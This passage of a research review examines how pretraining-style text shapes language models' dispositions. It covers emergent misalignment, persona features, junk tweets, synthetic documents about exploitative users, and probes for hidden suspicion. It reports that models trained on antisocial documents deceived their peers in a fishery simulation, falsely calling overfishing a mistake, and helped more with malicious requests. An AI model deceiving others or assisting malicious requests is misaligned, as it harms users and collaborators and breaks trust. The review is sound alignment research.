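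Pretraining can also have effects that appear only after post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with a version designed to instill a well-behaved persona from the start. At the end of pretraining, the two models scored 49.3 and 52.1 percent on a test of the intended values, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap emerged only after post-training that tied the persona to the assistant's role. If the same is true of unwanted traits, two models could seem equally civil before post-training and still become different assistants.

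### The toxic persona and the text behind it

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of content. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one.

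The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was labeled the "toxic persona." Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. Its activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. In some cases, this activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, before any misbehavior appeared in tests.

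To interpret the features, Wang and colleagues searched for the text that activated them most in an open version of GPT-2's training corpus, which is made up of pages linked on Reddit. The toxic persona feature responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine strongest features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of joke bad advice and scathing reviews of films and experiences. These are familiar kinds of online writing, so this is some of the best evidence that web text supplies material for a misbehaving assistant. But other features in the top ten responded to fan fiction and stories, where villains say terrible things as part of the plot.

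*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified 23 features in four open models that could cause misalignment when amplified, and ranked a million web pages from Olmo 3's corpus by how strongly they activated those features. The top pages were mostly blogs, opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. The pages that activated the sarcasm features covered all sorts of subjects but shared mockery and cynical criticism, so filtering by topic would miss much of this material.

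Vetter and colleagues also tested whether training on these pages could make a model misbehave. They selected pages for three of the features, lightly cleaned them up while keeping the original wording, and used a language model to write a matching user request for each page. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 of these pairs mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model that answered incoherently 32 percent of the time. The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on those gave misalignment rates of up to 10.8 percent, with far less incoherence.

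The subject of the pages still mattered. One of the models gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time when the machine-written pairs were inspired by the selected pages, and 4.0 percent when they were inspired by random web pages. The hostile content contributed only when it took the form of an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, rather than create a new one. They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

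Wang and colleagues got a similar result with flawed human-written answers and code. GPT-4o became misaligned only as it became incoherent, and the misalignment rate stayed below 1 percent among reasonably coherent models. They also found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, with about 120 examples of secure code enough to bring the misaligned model's rate down to 0.1 percent. This supports Hubinger's view that late training can outweigh earlier training, at least for misbehavior this blatant.

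Fine-tuning a finished model on a thousand web pages is also a poor imitation of pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens before it has any assistant persona to disturb. The direct test would be to train a model on a corpus with such pages removed or added, but Vetter and colleagues didn't have the computing budget for it.

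## Training experiments with social media posts and accounts of exploitative people

Continued pretraining costs far less than training two large models from scratch on different corpora. If copies of one model behave differently after further training on different kinds of text, the text is probably responsible, though it can be hard to tell which of its properties mattered. Researchers have continued pretraining models on tweets, on forum posts and court cases, and on machine-written documents about people who use AI to exploit others.

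### Popular tweets and ignored tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, after the slang term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. They continued pretraining four finished models on a public collection of a million Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, and three smaller models from the Qwen family.

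They defined "junk" in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the quality definition, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label clickbait, conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and boasts about an ideal lifestyle as junk, and accurate or thoughtful posts as high quality. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76 percent of the time.

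For each definition, Xing and colleagues made five mixtures, with 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 percent junk, and trained copies of the models on about 1.2 million tokens in three passes. They then trained every copy on 5,000 example requests and answers so that it could still follow instructions. The original models got the same 5,000 examples, so this step can't explain any difference between them and the copies.

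The clearest damage was to the models' abilities. As the share of engagement junk rose from 0 to 100 percent, Llama 3's accuracy on hard school science questions fell from 72.1 to 57.2 percent, mostly because it stopped reasoning before answering. It also became worse at finding information in long texts.

In the personality test, called TRAIT, the model reads descriptions of everyday situations and chooses one of four responses to each. Two of the four express the trait being tested, such as psychopathy. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher the more often the model chose those responses. The table shows Llama 3's scores.

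| Trait and definition of junk | Before training | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, engagement | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Psychopathy, quality | 2.2 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 9.3 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism, engagement | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness, engagement | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Agreeableness, quality | 75.6 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 82.0 |

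The rise in psychopathy from 2.2 to 75.7 is the study's most striking personality result, but about half of that rise (37.5 of 73.5 points) also appeared in the copy trained only on control posts. Those posts were long and had no reactions, so neither brevity nor popularity can explain that half.

Something common to all tweets might be responsible, or further training of any kind might weaken the effects of the developer's post-training. One of the study's checks supports the second explanation, at least for safety. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 on ordinary cleaned web pages instead of tweets, its score for complying with harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 75.2, compared with only 68.0 after the control tweets. They didn't report personality scores for the model trained on web pages, so the cause of the 39.7 figure remains unknown.

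A model can also score higher on this test without any change of character. Two of the four responses express the trait, so a model that chose at random would score about 50. Damage that made Llama 3 guess more often would raise its psychopathy score from 2.2. Guessing could explain much of the rise to 39.7, but not a score of 75.7.

### What the junk posts had in common

The engagement definition combines shortness and popularity, and the junk posts were less than a third as long as the controls. Xing and colleagues separated their effects by training on posts chosen only for length or only for popularity. Short posts raised Llama 3's compliance with harmful requests by 28.6 points compared with long ones, while popular posts raised it by 6.4 points compared with unpopular ones. Popularity lowered accuracy on the science questions by 16.6 points, and shortness lowered it by 10.0. This comparison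 didn't include the personality test, so the increase in psychopathy could come from either property.

Neither definition measures hostility. One is based on length and popularity, so it can include a football score or a joke about the weather. The quality definition comes closer to measuring exaggeration, since it counts exaggerated claims and sensational headlines as junk, but it also counts spam, boasting and posts too brief to mean much.

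Xing and colleagues ran classifiers on samples of 5,000 posts from each set. The average toxicity score was 0.052 for junk and 0.031 for controls under the engagement definition, and 0.054 and 0.017 under the quality definition. The toxicity gap was larger under the quality definition, yet training on that junk made Llama 3 more agreeable and slightly less narcissistic. If hostile language caused the personality changes, we would expect the opposite. Engagement junk stood out for its negative sentiment, averaging 0.175 compared with 0.058 for its controls, which may be a better clue to the cause of those changes than toxicity.

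The other three models amount to a replication within the study, and they mostly fail to reproduce the psychopathy result. These are the scores under the engagement definition:

| Model | Before training | After control posts | After all-junk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

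For every model, the copy trained on junk tweets scored higher than the copy trained on control tweets. But in the Qwen models the differences were 0.8 to 7.8 points, and Qwen 3 scored far lower after training on junk than before any training on tweets. The Llama figure alone would be a badly misleading guide to how tweets affect models in general.

Some of the damage to ability persisted. After Xing and colleagues tried to repair the all-junk Llama model with up to 50,000 instruction examples, it still scored 17.3 percentage points below the original on the science questions. Training less aggressively on the tweets, with updates a tenth of the usual size, shrank the gap between junk and control on the test of long texts from 18.7 points to 4.3. The study provides good evidence that a concentrated dose of short, popular tweets can harm a finished model's reasoning, but much less evidence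 about whether such tweets make a model hostile.

### Personality scores after forum posts and court cases

If the style of training text shapes personality, a model trained on forum arguments should differ from one trained on novels or legal opinions. For *Experiences Build Characters* (March 2026), Wang, Zhuang and Liu trained eleven copies of the Llama 3 8B base model on about 69 million tokens each, using different combinations of sources such as literature, medical papers, code and forum posts. They then gave each copy a 1,000-item questionnaire that scores the "Big Five" personality traits from 1 to 5.

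Agreeableness, which covers kindness and sympathy, is the trait most relevant to this report's question. The table gives the scores for the three combinations that included online discussion, and the highest and lowest scores among the other combinations. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer forums, and Hacker News is a discussion site for people in technology.

| Text used for further training | Agreeableness |
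|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.07 |
| Hacker News and software projects | 3.11 |
| Hacker News, Stack Exchange and company emails | 3.08 |
| Stack Exchange and software projects | 2.88 |
| Scientific preprints and mathematics | 3.14 |
| US court cases | 2.86 |

Copies trained on combinations that included forum posts scored both above and below the original model on agreeableness, and the least agreeable copy was trained on court cases. Extraversion fell in all eleven copies, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16, so that drop isn't evidence of an effect specific to forum posts either.

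These scores probably do not measure personality at all. Answers picked at random from 1 to 5 would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The original model's five averages ranged from 3.07 to 3.33, and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44, which is very close to random. A base model has also had no training in answering questionnaires. If the 1,000 items are divided evenly among the five traits, chance alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.1. Two models answering at random would then quite often differ by 0.2, roughly the difference between the original model and the one trained on court cases.

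The study nevertheless explains the differences by features of the texts. For example, it attributes the mathematics model's agreeableness to the "we" of academic writing, and the Stack Exchange model's lower score to blunt corrections of other people's code. These are reasonable guesses, and the second fits the worry that models pick up bad manners from online text. But with eleven models, five traits and five measures of language, some pattern will appear by chance. To show that blunt corrections lower agreeableness, the researchers would have needed to train a model on the same technical answers with the bluntness removed.

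Tests built around situations avoid some of these problems. Xing and colleagues defend their use of TRAIT by arguing that it asks for decisions in concrete scenarios instead of self-descriptions, and that its developers found it robust to changes in the prompt. It seems more informative than asking a model whether it is talkative, though a model may not act on the option it picks from a list.

### Documents that describe users as exploiters

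*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence that pretraining-style text can change how a model treats people, although its training text contained no quarrels. The paper tests whether descriptions of the people who use AI affect a model's behavior toward people. The experiment used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text and present the world in a chosen way.

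They began with 1,625 scenarios based on published reports of how people use chatbots, each combining a field, a type of user and a task. A language model then wrote four matched versions of each document, as news articles, research papers, forum threads, policy briefs and so on. The versions described the same task but gave users different motives:

- Prosocial users want to help others.
- Self-advancing users pursue their own goals by legitimate means.
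- Task-focused users just want the job done.
- Antisocial users seek an advantage by exploiting others.

In one set, for instance, researchers use AI to review literature. In the prosocial version, they want to make findings accessible to others, while in the antisocial version, they leave out contrary evidence, mislead funders and put rival groups at a disadvantage. Each version presents its motive as the most common one among AI users, either as an established finding or as something the reader already knows.

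Kumar and colleagues trained copies of a finished model, Qwen3-32B, on each of the four corpora, each with about 12,000 documents. They repeated the training three times for each corpus because results can vary between runs. Afterward, the antisocial models endorsed the antisocial account of users 98 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the original model. The antisocial models also scored lower on a questionnaire about trust in other people, averaging 1.7 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the original model.

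### Money sent to people and to a machine

Kumar and colleagues used a trust game to test whether these beliefs affected decisions. The model has $10 and can send any whole number of dollars to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. The model therefore gains by sending money to somebody fair and loses by sending it to somebody selfish. In some versions, the model first saw a record of ten exchanges showing the other player to be generous or exploitative. In others, a random device set the amount returned.

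| Other player and record of ten exchanges | Original model | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial models were wary of AI users, even those with a record of generosity. They sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but most of their money to a machine with the same record. A general reluctance to part with money would have reduced both amounts, so the models distrusted people in particular, especially the group the documents had described.

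Questionnaire answers can also be a poor guide to behavior in the game. When there was no record, the antisocial models sent a stranger $3.47 on average, more than twice the original model's $1.54, despite scoring far lower on trust in people. This may be because the training changed how freely the models gave money away. In a version where the other player could return nothing, the original model gave a person nothing and the antisocial models gave about $3, although the amount varied greatly between training runs. Comparing the prosocial and antisocial models with each other is more trustworthy than comparing either with the original, because both had the same kind of training.

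### Reading bad motives into harmless requests

Another test by Kumar and colleagues comes closest to measuring uncharitable reading. They took 300 tasks, each written as a benign, a malicious and an ambiguous request, and asked the models whether the user's intent was positive, neutral or negative. The antisocial models attributed negative intent to 78 percent of the benign requests and 99 percent of the ambiguous ones. The original model and those trained on the other three corpora did so for at most 2 percent of the benign requests and at most 23 percent of the ambiguous ones.

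Kumar and colleagues also showed the models five earlier requests from the same user. All the trained models except the antisocial ones were much more likely to read an ambiguous request negatively after exploitative requests than after kind ones. The history made no difference to the antisocial models. They may have been ignoring it, but they already read 99 percent of ambiguous requests negatively, so exploitative requests could hardly raise that rate. It is more worrying that kind requests didn't lower it.

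The suspicion also appeared when users asked for personal advice. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate the price of a car part, when she had already done a lot for him that year. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance. An antisocial model described her request as a "tool for emotional leverage" and a way to punish her husband. Words about manipulation, deception or gaining an advantage appeared in 36 percent of the antisocial models' descriptions of users, and in 8 percent or less of the other models' descriptions.

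Despite this suspicion, the antisocial models were more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests. On a scale from 0 (refusing) to 1 (helping directly), they scored 0.27 and the original scored 0.03. They were slightly less helpful with benign requests, scoring 0.79 against 0.87. If the documents had only made the models more suspicious of people, the models should have refused malicious requests more often. The documents seem to have had another effect as well, and the next experiment supports this.

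### One exploiter in a fishery

In the fishery simulation, five models share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and each has instructions to maximize its own long-term income. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double in number, up to 100 tons. If each model takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the stock returns to 100 tons, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely.

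All five groups made up of original models kept fish in the lake for the full 12 months. Kumar and colleagues then replaced one member. Of the 15 groups with a prosocial replacement, 14 lasted the year, but none with an antisocial replacement did, and their fish ran out after 3.7 months on average. The antisocial model took 23.3 tons in the first month, and in every run its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. In one run, it agreed to a limit of 10 tons, chose to catch 12 because the excess would be easy to explain away, and told the group the extra catch had been a mistake.

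Models trained to believe that people exploit each other became exploitative themselves. On the psychopathy part of TRAIT, the antisocial models chose the callous responses 96 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. In this case, their behavior agreed with the questionnaire. Their answers to questions designed to reveal emergent misalignment received an average alignment rating of 23 out of 100, compared with 84 for the original model.

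There are at least two ways to explain this. The model may have learned that everybody cheats and that cooperation is foolish. Or it may have learned the exploiter's role from 12,000 descriptions of exploiters and started to play it, which would fit the persona selection model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though the second seems to better explain the extra help with malicious requests.

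The simulation results call for some caution, partly because the trained models often failed to answer in the required format. Kumar and colleagues gave all the models, including the original, extra training in using tools before the simulation, which reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Groups of only prosocial models lasted the year in just 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original models did, so some of the harm may come from the training method rather than the message of the training data.

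### Gloomy text, small doses and a second model

The antisocial documents describe a different motive from the others, but they are also unpleasant to read, and some may show an AI assistant helping with something shameful. Kumar and colleagues tested whether either of these other differences could explain the results.

To test the effect of gloom, control models were trained on emotional stories about people who suffer bad luck through nobody's fault, such as a young man whose orchard loses its blossoms to frost. Unlike the antisocial models, they attributed negative intent about as rarely as the original model, and words about manipulation appeared in only 4 percent of their descriptions of users. They sent less money than the original model in the trust game, $2.50 compared with $3.50, so gloomy text wasn't completely harmless. They also failed to play the fishery game properly, producing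 long tales of misfortune when asked for the size of their catch. The control is therefore convincing evidence that gloom doesn't explain the antisocial models' suspicion of users, but it can't show whether gloom explains their fishery result.

To test the effect of describing AI behavior, the researchers regenerated the antisocial corpus with instructions to leave out what the assistant was like. The resulting models still endorsed the antisocial account, had little trust in people and ruined the fishery. By contrast, models trained on text about misaligned AI, taken from the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment of Tice and colleagues, rarely endorsed the antisocial account of users, and 5 of 15 groups with one such member lasted the year. But that text left the alignment rating almost unchanged at 85, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when stories about AI do make a model misbehave.

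Real corpora aren't full of documents about exploiters, so in the dose experiment Kumar and colleagues mixed the antisocial documents with ordinary web text in different proportions. When antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the tokens (about 130 documents, each used three times in training), the models endorsed the antisocial account 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for models trained on web text alone. However, this result concerns stated beliefs. The experiment tested behavior only in the trust game, where the amounts sent didn't follow the dose in any simple way. It is therefore unknown whether 1 percent is enough to make a model suspect harmless requests or cheat at fishing.

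Kumar and colleagues repeated much of the work on Olmo 3.1 32B. The main pattern held. The models adopted the beliefs in their documents, and antisocial training again led to lower transfers, talk of manipulation and the worst alignment rating. Several details changed:

- Antisocial Olmo sent a stranger $1.1, less than both the prosocial version ($3.4) and the original ($2.3). It expected slightly more money back than the prosocial version did, so its low transfers don't seem to come from pessimism about the return.
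- Both versions sent more to an exploitative machine than to an exploitative person, but prosocial Olmo sent the machine more than antisocial Olmo did, the reverse of the result with Qwen.
- The original Olmo was much worse at managing the lake, and only 3 of 5 groups lasted the year. With one antisocial member none of 15 did, and with one prosocial member 7 did. Groups made up entirely of prosocial models always ran out of fish.

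The Olmo results don't include the test of intent, so the 78 percent figure comes from a single model. The same team also ran the replication, using the same documents. An independent replication would be most useful if it used documents generated by a different language model, in case some quirk in the original documents contributed to the effect.

### How far the results apply to pretraining

All three experiments differ from the pretraining of a commercial model in scale, timing and content.

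| | Starting model | Text | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Finished | Tweets | About 3.7 million |
| Wang, Zhuang and Liu | Base | One to three sources per model | About 69 million |
| Kumar and colleagues | Finished | Machine-written documents with one message | About 43 million |
| Pretraining of Olmo 3 | Untrained | Web pages, academic documents, code and more | Up to 5.9 trillion |

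The effects look more impressive because the amount of new text was tiny compared with a normal corpus. But the model trained on that text last, and it made up all or most of the training data at that stage. In a normal corpus, a document about exploiters is mixed in with millions of others, including many about kind or ordinary people.

The order of training also matters. In two of these studies, the model had already been through post-training, and the new text could undo some of it. Xing and colleagues followed the tweets with a brief round of instruction tuning, which is much less than a developer's full post-training. Their results, like those of Kumar and colleagues, apply most directly to a company that updates a finished model with fresh text from the web. To find out which effects of the text persist after full post-training, researchers have to change the pretraining corpus before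 post-training, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI and Li and colleagues did with toxic text.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training data doesn't produce the antisocial view of users. Kumar and colleagues asked five leading commercial models what people mostly use AI for, and all five ranked legitimate self-advancement first. Those models were presumably trained on plenty of forum posts and news reports about fraud. Their developers may have trained them out of the antisocial view, or the texts expressing it may have been too few, or too mixed with others, to have much effect.

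Another difference, perhaps the most important, is that a document describing people as exploitative makes a claim about the world, often in calm prose, while two people insulting each other in a thread make no such claim. The *Social Priors* experiment therefore tests how a model learns its view of people, but not whether it copies a hostile manner. It also suggests that online complaints about dishonest sellers, selfish relatives or lying politicians deserve the most attention, because they describe bad motives at length and resemble the antisocial documents more closely than a flame war does.

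But those complaints are about particular people, while the antisocial documents presented exploitation as the main motive of a whole population. A useful next experiment would be to train a model on real complaint threads, with matched threads about people who behaved well, and repeat the test of intent.

### Models trained on text from before the internet

Researchers can also test what the web contributes by training a model without it. *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026. They pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design, using the same amount of computation, on web pages from the FineWeb corpus.

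Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all modern language models have learned from the web, directly or through text written by other models. Some of what researchers believe about language models in general, including their dispositions, may therefore be true only of models trained on the web. The results in the release concern other subjects, such as knowledge, numeracy, programming and how surprising later events are to the model. But researchers could also test dispositions, because talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. They could give both base models the same neutral openings and count how often each continues with an insult, a suspicion or an overstatement.

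Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They tested its general ability and whether it knew about events after its cutoff date. Almost 98 percent of the tokens come from books in Harvard's library. Less than half a percent come from parliamentary debates and criminal trials, in which people argued face to face. Leaving out the web therefore replaces one kind of writing with another and doesn't supply the in-person talk that online discussion should be compared with.

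Turning such a model into an assistant can introduce habits from modern web text. Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to converse partly from old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, but they also used a modern Claude model to grade its answers. After that training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like a web article. Some of the finished Talkie's manners must therefore come from a model trained on the web. Luo and colleagues avoided this by using only answers made from the words of old documents, apart from a short list of common function words. Comparing base models would avoid the problem altogether.

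Even a clear difference between Talkie and its twin would be hard to interpret. Their training texts differ in age, subject and the values of their writers, and whole passages of the older text are garbled because software misread the scanned pages. Older published writing can also be unkind, and Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie can offend users because it reflects the culture it learned from. A model could write more courteously than its twin but describe most of humanity less favorably. To isolate the effect of online disinhibition, researchers would need twins trained on writing from the same years and about the same subjects, one on edited articles and letters and the other on posts published without review.

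## Tests of finished models for hostility, charity and exaggeration

If disinhibited writing had shaped finished models, they should be ruder, more suspicious or more prone to exaggeration than people. In most tests, they are more polite than people and more generous about others' motives. They do exaggerate, but forum posts are not the most likely source.

The results depend a good deal on which people researchers compare the models with. Many of these studies use posts from X or Reddit, because public posts are easy to collect. A model that is politer than Reddit users are in their posts could still be ruder than those users are in person.

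### Toxic continuations before and after post-training

Researchers can test how post-training affects hostility by comparing a base model with its finished version. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) did this for two small open models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*. They gave each model short openings to continue, some toxic and some harmless, and scored the continuations with Perspective API.

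| Model | Harmless openings, base | Harmless openings, finished | Toxic openings, base | Toxic openings, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 2.6% | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 4.7% | 99.5% | 79.3% |

These percentages are probably the share of openings that led to a toxic continuation. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but the base Llama's average would then be higher than its expected maximum score of 0.84, which cannot happen. If each opening had several continuations and counted as toxic when any one of them was, the share of all continuations that were toxic would be lower.

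Post-training made toxic continuations of harmless openings about five to eight times rarer. It helped much less when the opening was toxic, which fits the idea that a model adapts to whoever seems to be writing. Some of the improvement may come from refusals, since one continuation includes "I can't engage with that kind of language."

Both models are from 2023 or 2024. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't release their base versions, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on those models.

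### Models playing customers and posters

An assistant may be polite only because its role calls for it. A stricter test is to have the model write as an ordinary person, since ordinary people are sometimes curt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the same airline and retail customers. Each had to complete a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, by chatting with an AI service agent.

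When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15.3 percent of people's messages. Very short messages made up 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's total and 29.0 percent of people's. When the conversation went badly, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous," while models tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1 percent of its messages, and people did so in 8.4 percent. The researchers counted these behaviors with word lists and text patterns, so the figures are approximate.

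Some models newer than GPT-4o resembled people more closely in certain respects. Zhou and colleagues scored each model's similarity to people from 0 to 100. For reactions to problems, which include accusations and emotional language, GPT-5.1 scored 88.1, while groups of people scored 93.5 when compared with each other. For style, which includes politeness, the best of the main models they report scored 60.8, compared with 87.4 for people.

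The human participants were also acting and had no real flight at stake, so real customers may be even angrier. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. Models received a user's profile and past behavior and had to write what that user would say to customer service. Real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive, and more polite. The researchers had removed interactions flagged as harmful, such as hate speech, so the full gap may be wider.

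Asking for more realism doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Evidence from social media supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics community. Even after the researchers tuned the imitations, a classifier told them from real replies 70 to 80 percent of the time. Toxicity remained one of the most useful clues, but that doesn't show whether the models were too mild or too harsh. Base models were generally harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions, so post-training seems to have made the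 models write less like people on social media.

The direction is clearer in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025). About 5 percent of the X users' replies in that study were toxic. Models given only a user's political leaning rarely wrote toxic replies to the same tweets, but they became more toxic when the prompt included the user's own tweets.

Post-training best explains this politeness, since the base models that researchers could test were ruder. Developers also have a reason to train for it, because human evaluators in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) preferred the models' polite replies over those written by people.

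### The motives of a whistleblower

The most detailed test of charity is *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, by Xiaoyan Wu and Fan Shi. It uses a story in which a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for services patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells no one or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

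Respondents rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, with three statements for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate someone. The human ratings came from two earlier experiments by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one, 125 participants imagined learning of the events directly, and in the other, 742 imagined hearing about them later.

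Wu and Shi gave the same story and statements to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and to four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). The models answered as respondents whose age, gender and student status matched the human samples. The table shows how far the models' ratings were from people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Claude models |
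|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.59 to 1.59 higher |
| Duty, reported to the clinic or authorities | 0.08 lower to 0.60 higher | Within 0.4 |
| Duty, reported to a newspaper | 1.36 higher | 0.47 to 1.21 higher |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower |
| Intent to harm | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower |

Five models from an earlier study by the researchers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the same general pattern. The Claude results date from October 2026, so this is one of the few findings here on recent commercial models.

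When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated his sense of duty 0.37 points lower than people did and his concern for others 0.85 points lower. It seems to have rated someone who does the right thing more favourably than people did, and someone who doesn't less favourably.

### Whether the model hides its suspicions

A low malice rating might reflect the model's actual assessment of Dr Bauer, or the model might have learned suspicion from the web and then learned in post-training not to express it. The second possibility matters for pretraining because the suspicion would still be in the model.

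To distinguish between them, Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's activations how strongly it represents something. They trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. They then applied the probes to Gemma's activations just before it gave each rating.

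They put the probe readings and the ratings on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. Hidden suspicion would appear as a high probe reading with a low rating.

| Motive | Probe, reported to clinic | Rating, reported to clinic | Probe, reported to authorities | Rating, reported to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
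| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For intent to harm and self-interest, the probe readings were low and didn't differ significantly from Gemma's ratings. The probes could detect malice, since the reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story described Dr Bauer as wanting to harm Dr Schmitt. For duty and concern for others, Gemma's ratings were well above its probe readings, so the ratings indicated more virtue than Gemma seemed to represent. However, a probe detects only one kind of signal, and Gemma could represent suspicion in some other form.

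Wu and Shi also tested the base version of Gemma, hoping to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Its ratings were nearly useless because they differed by only about half a point between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite, compared with about two and a half points in the finished model. But the probes detected no more intent to harm in the base model than in the finished one, which is weak evidence against the idea that pretraining left Gemma suspicious and post-training hid it.

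### What people and Gemma write unprompted

Asking people to rate malice on a scale prompts them to consider it, so Wu and Shi also looked at free text. In another experiment by Brotzeller and colleagues, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had misled customers, and explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of answers named a hostile motive, such as revenge. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version, and hostile motives appeared in 0 to 1 percent of completions.

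The model named a hostile motive in 55 to 93 percent of completions when one added sentence gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues. When the added sentence was an irrelevant one about Stephan moving an armchair, the figure stayed between 0 and 7 percent.

The free-text comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat. People wrote whole answers, while the researchers coded only the first sentence of each of Gemma's completions, which left less room for a second, meaner motive. The ratings don't have this problem, and they show a gap in the same direction.

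Both stories involve wrongdoing at work that someone can report, and most people would approve of reporting it. The stories can't show how a model interprets a curt email, a political opponent or an odd request from a user. The scenes from hostile attribution questionnaires, such as the spilled coffee, would be a useful next test because nobody in them does anything admirable.

There is also no fact about why a fictional doctor acted, so the models' kinder reading isn't necessarily a mistake, and people may be too suspicious. Either way, if models had absorbed the uncharitable commentary that people post about each other, we would expect them to attribute more malice than people do, not less. The result also agrees with the *Social Priors* experiment, where the original Qwen model rarely inferred bad intent from harmless requests.

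### Taking the side of the person who asks

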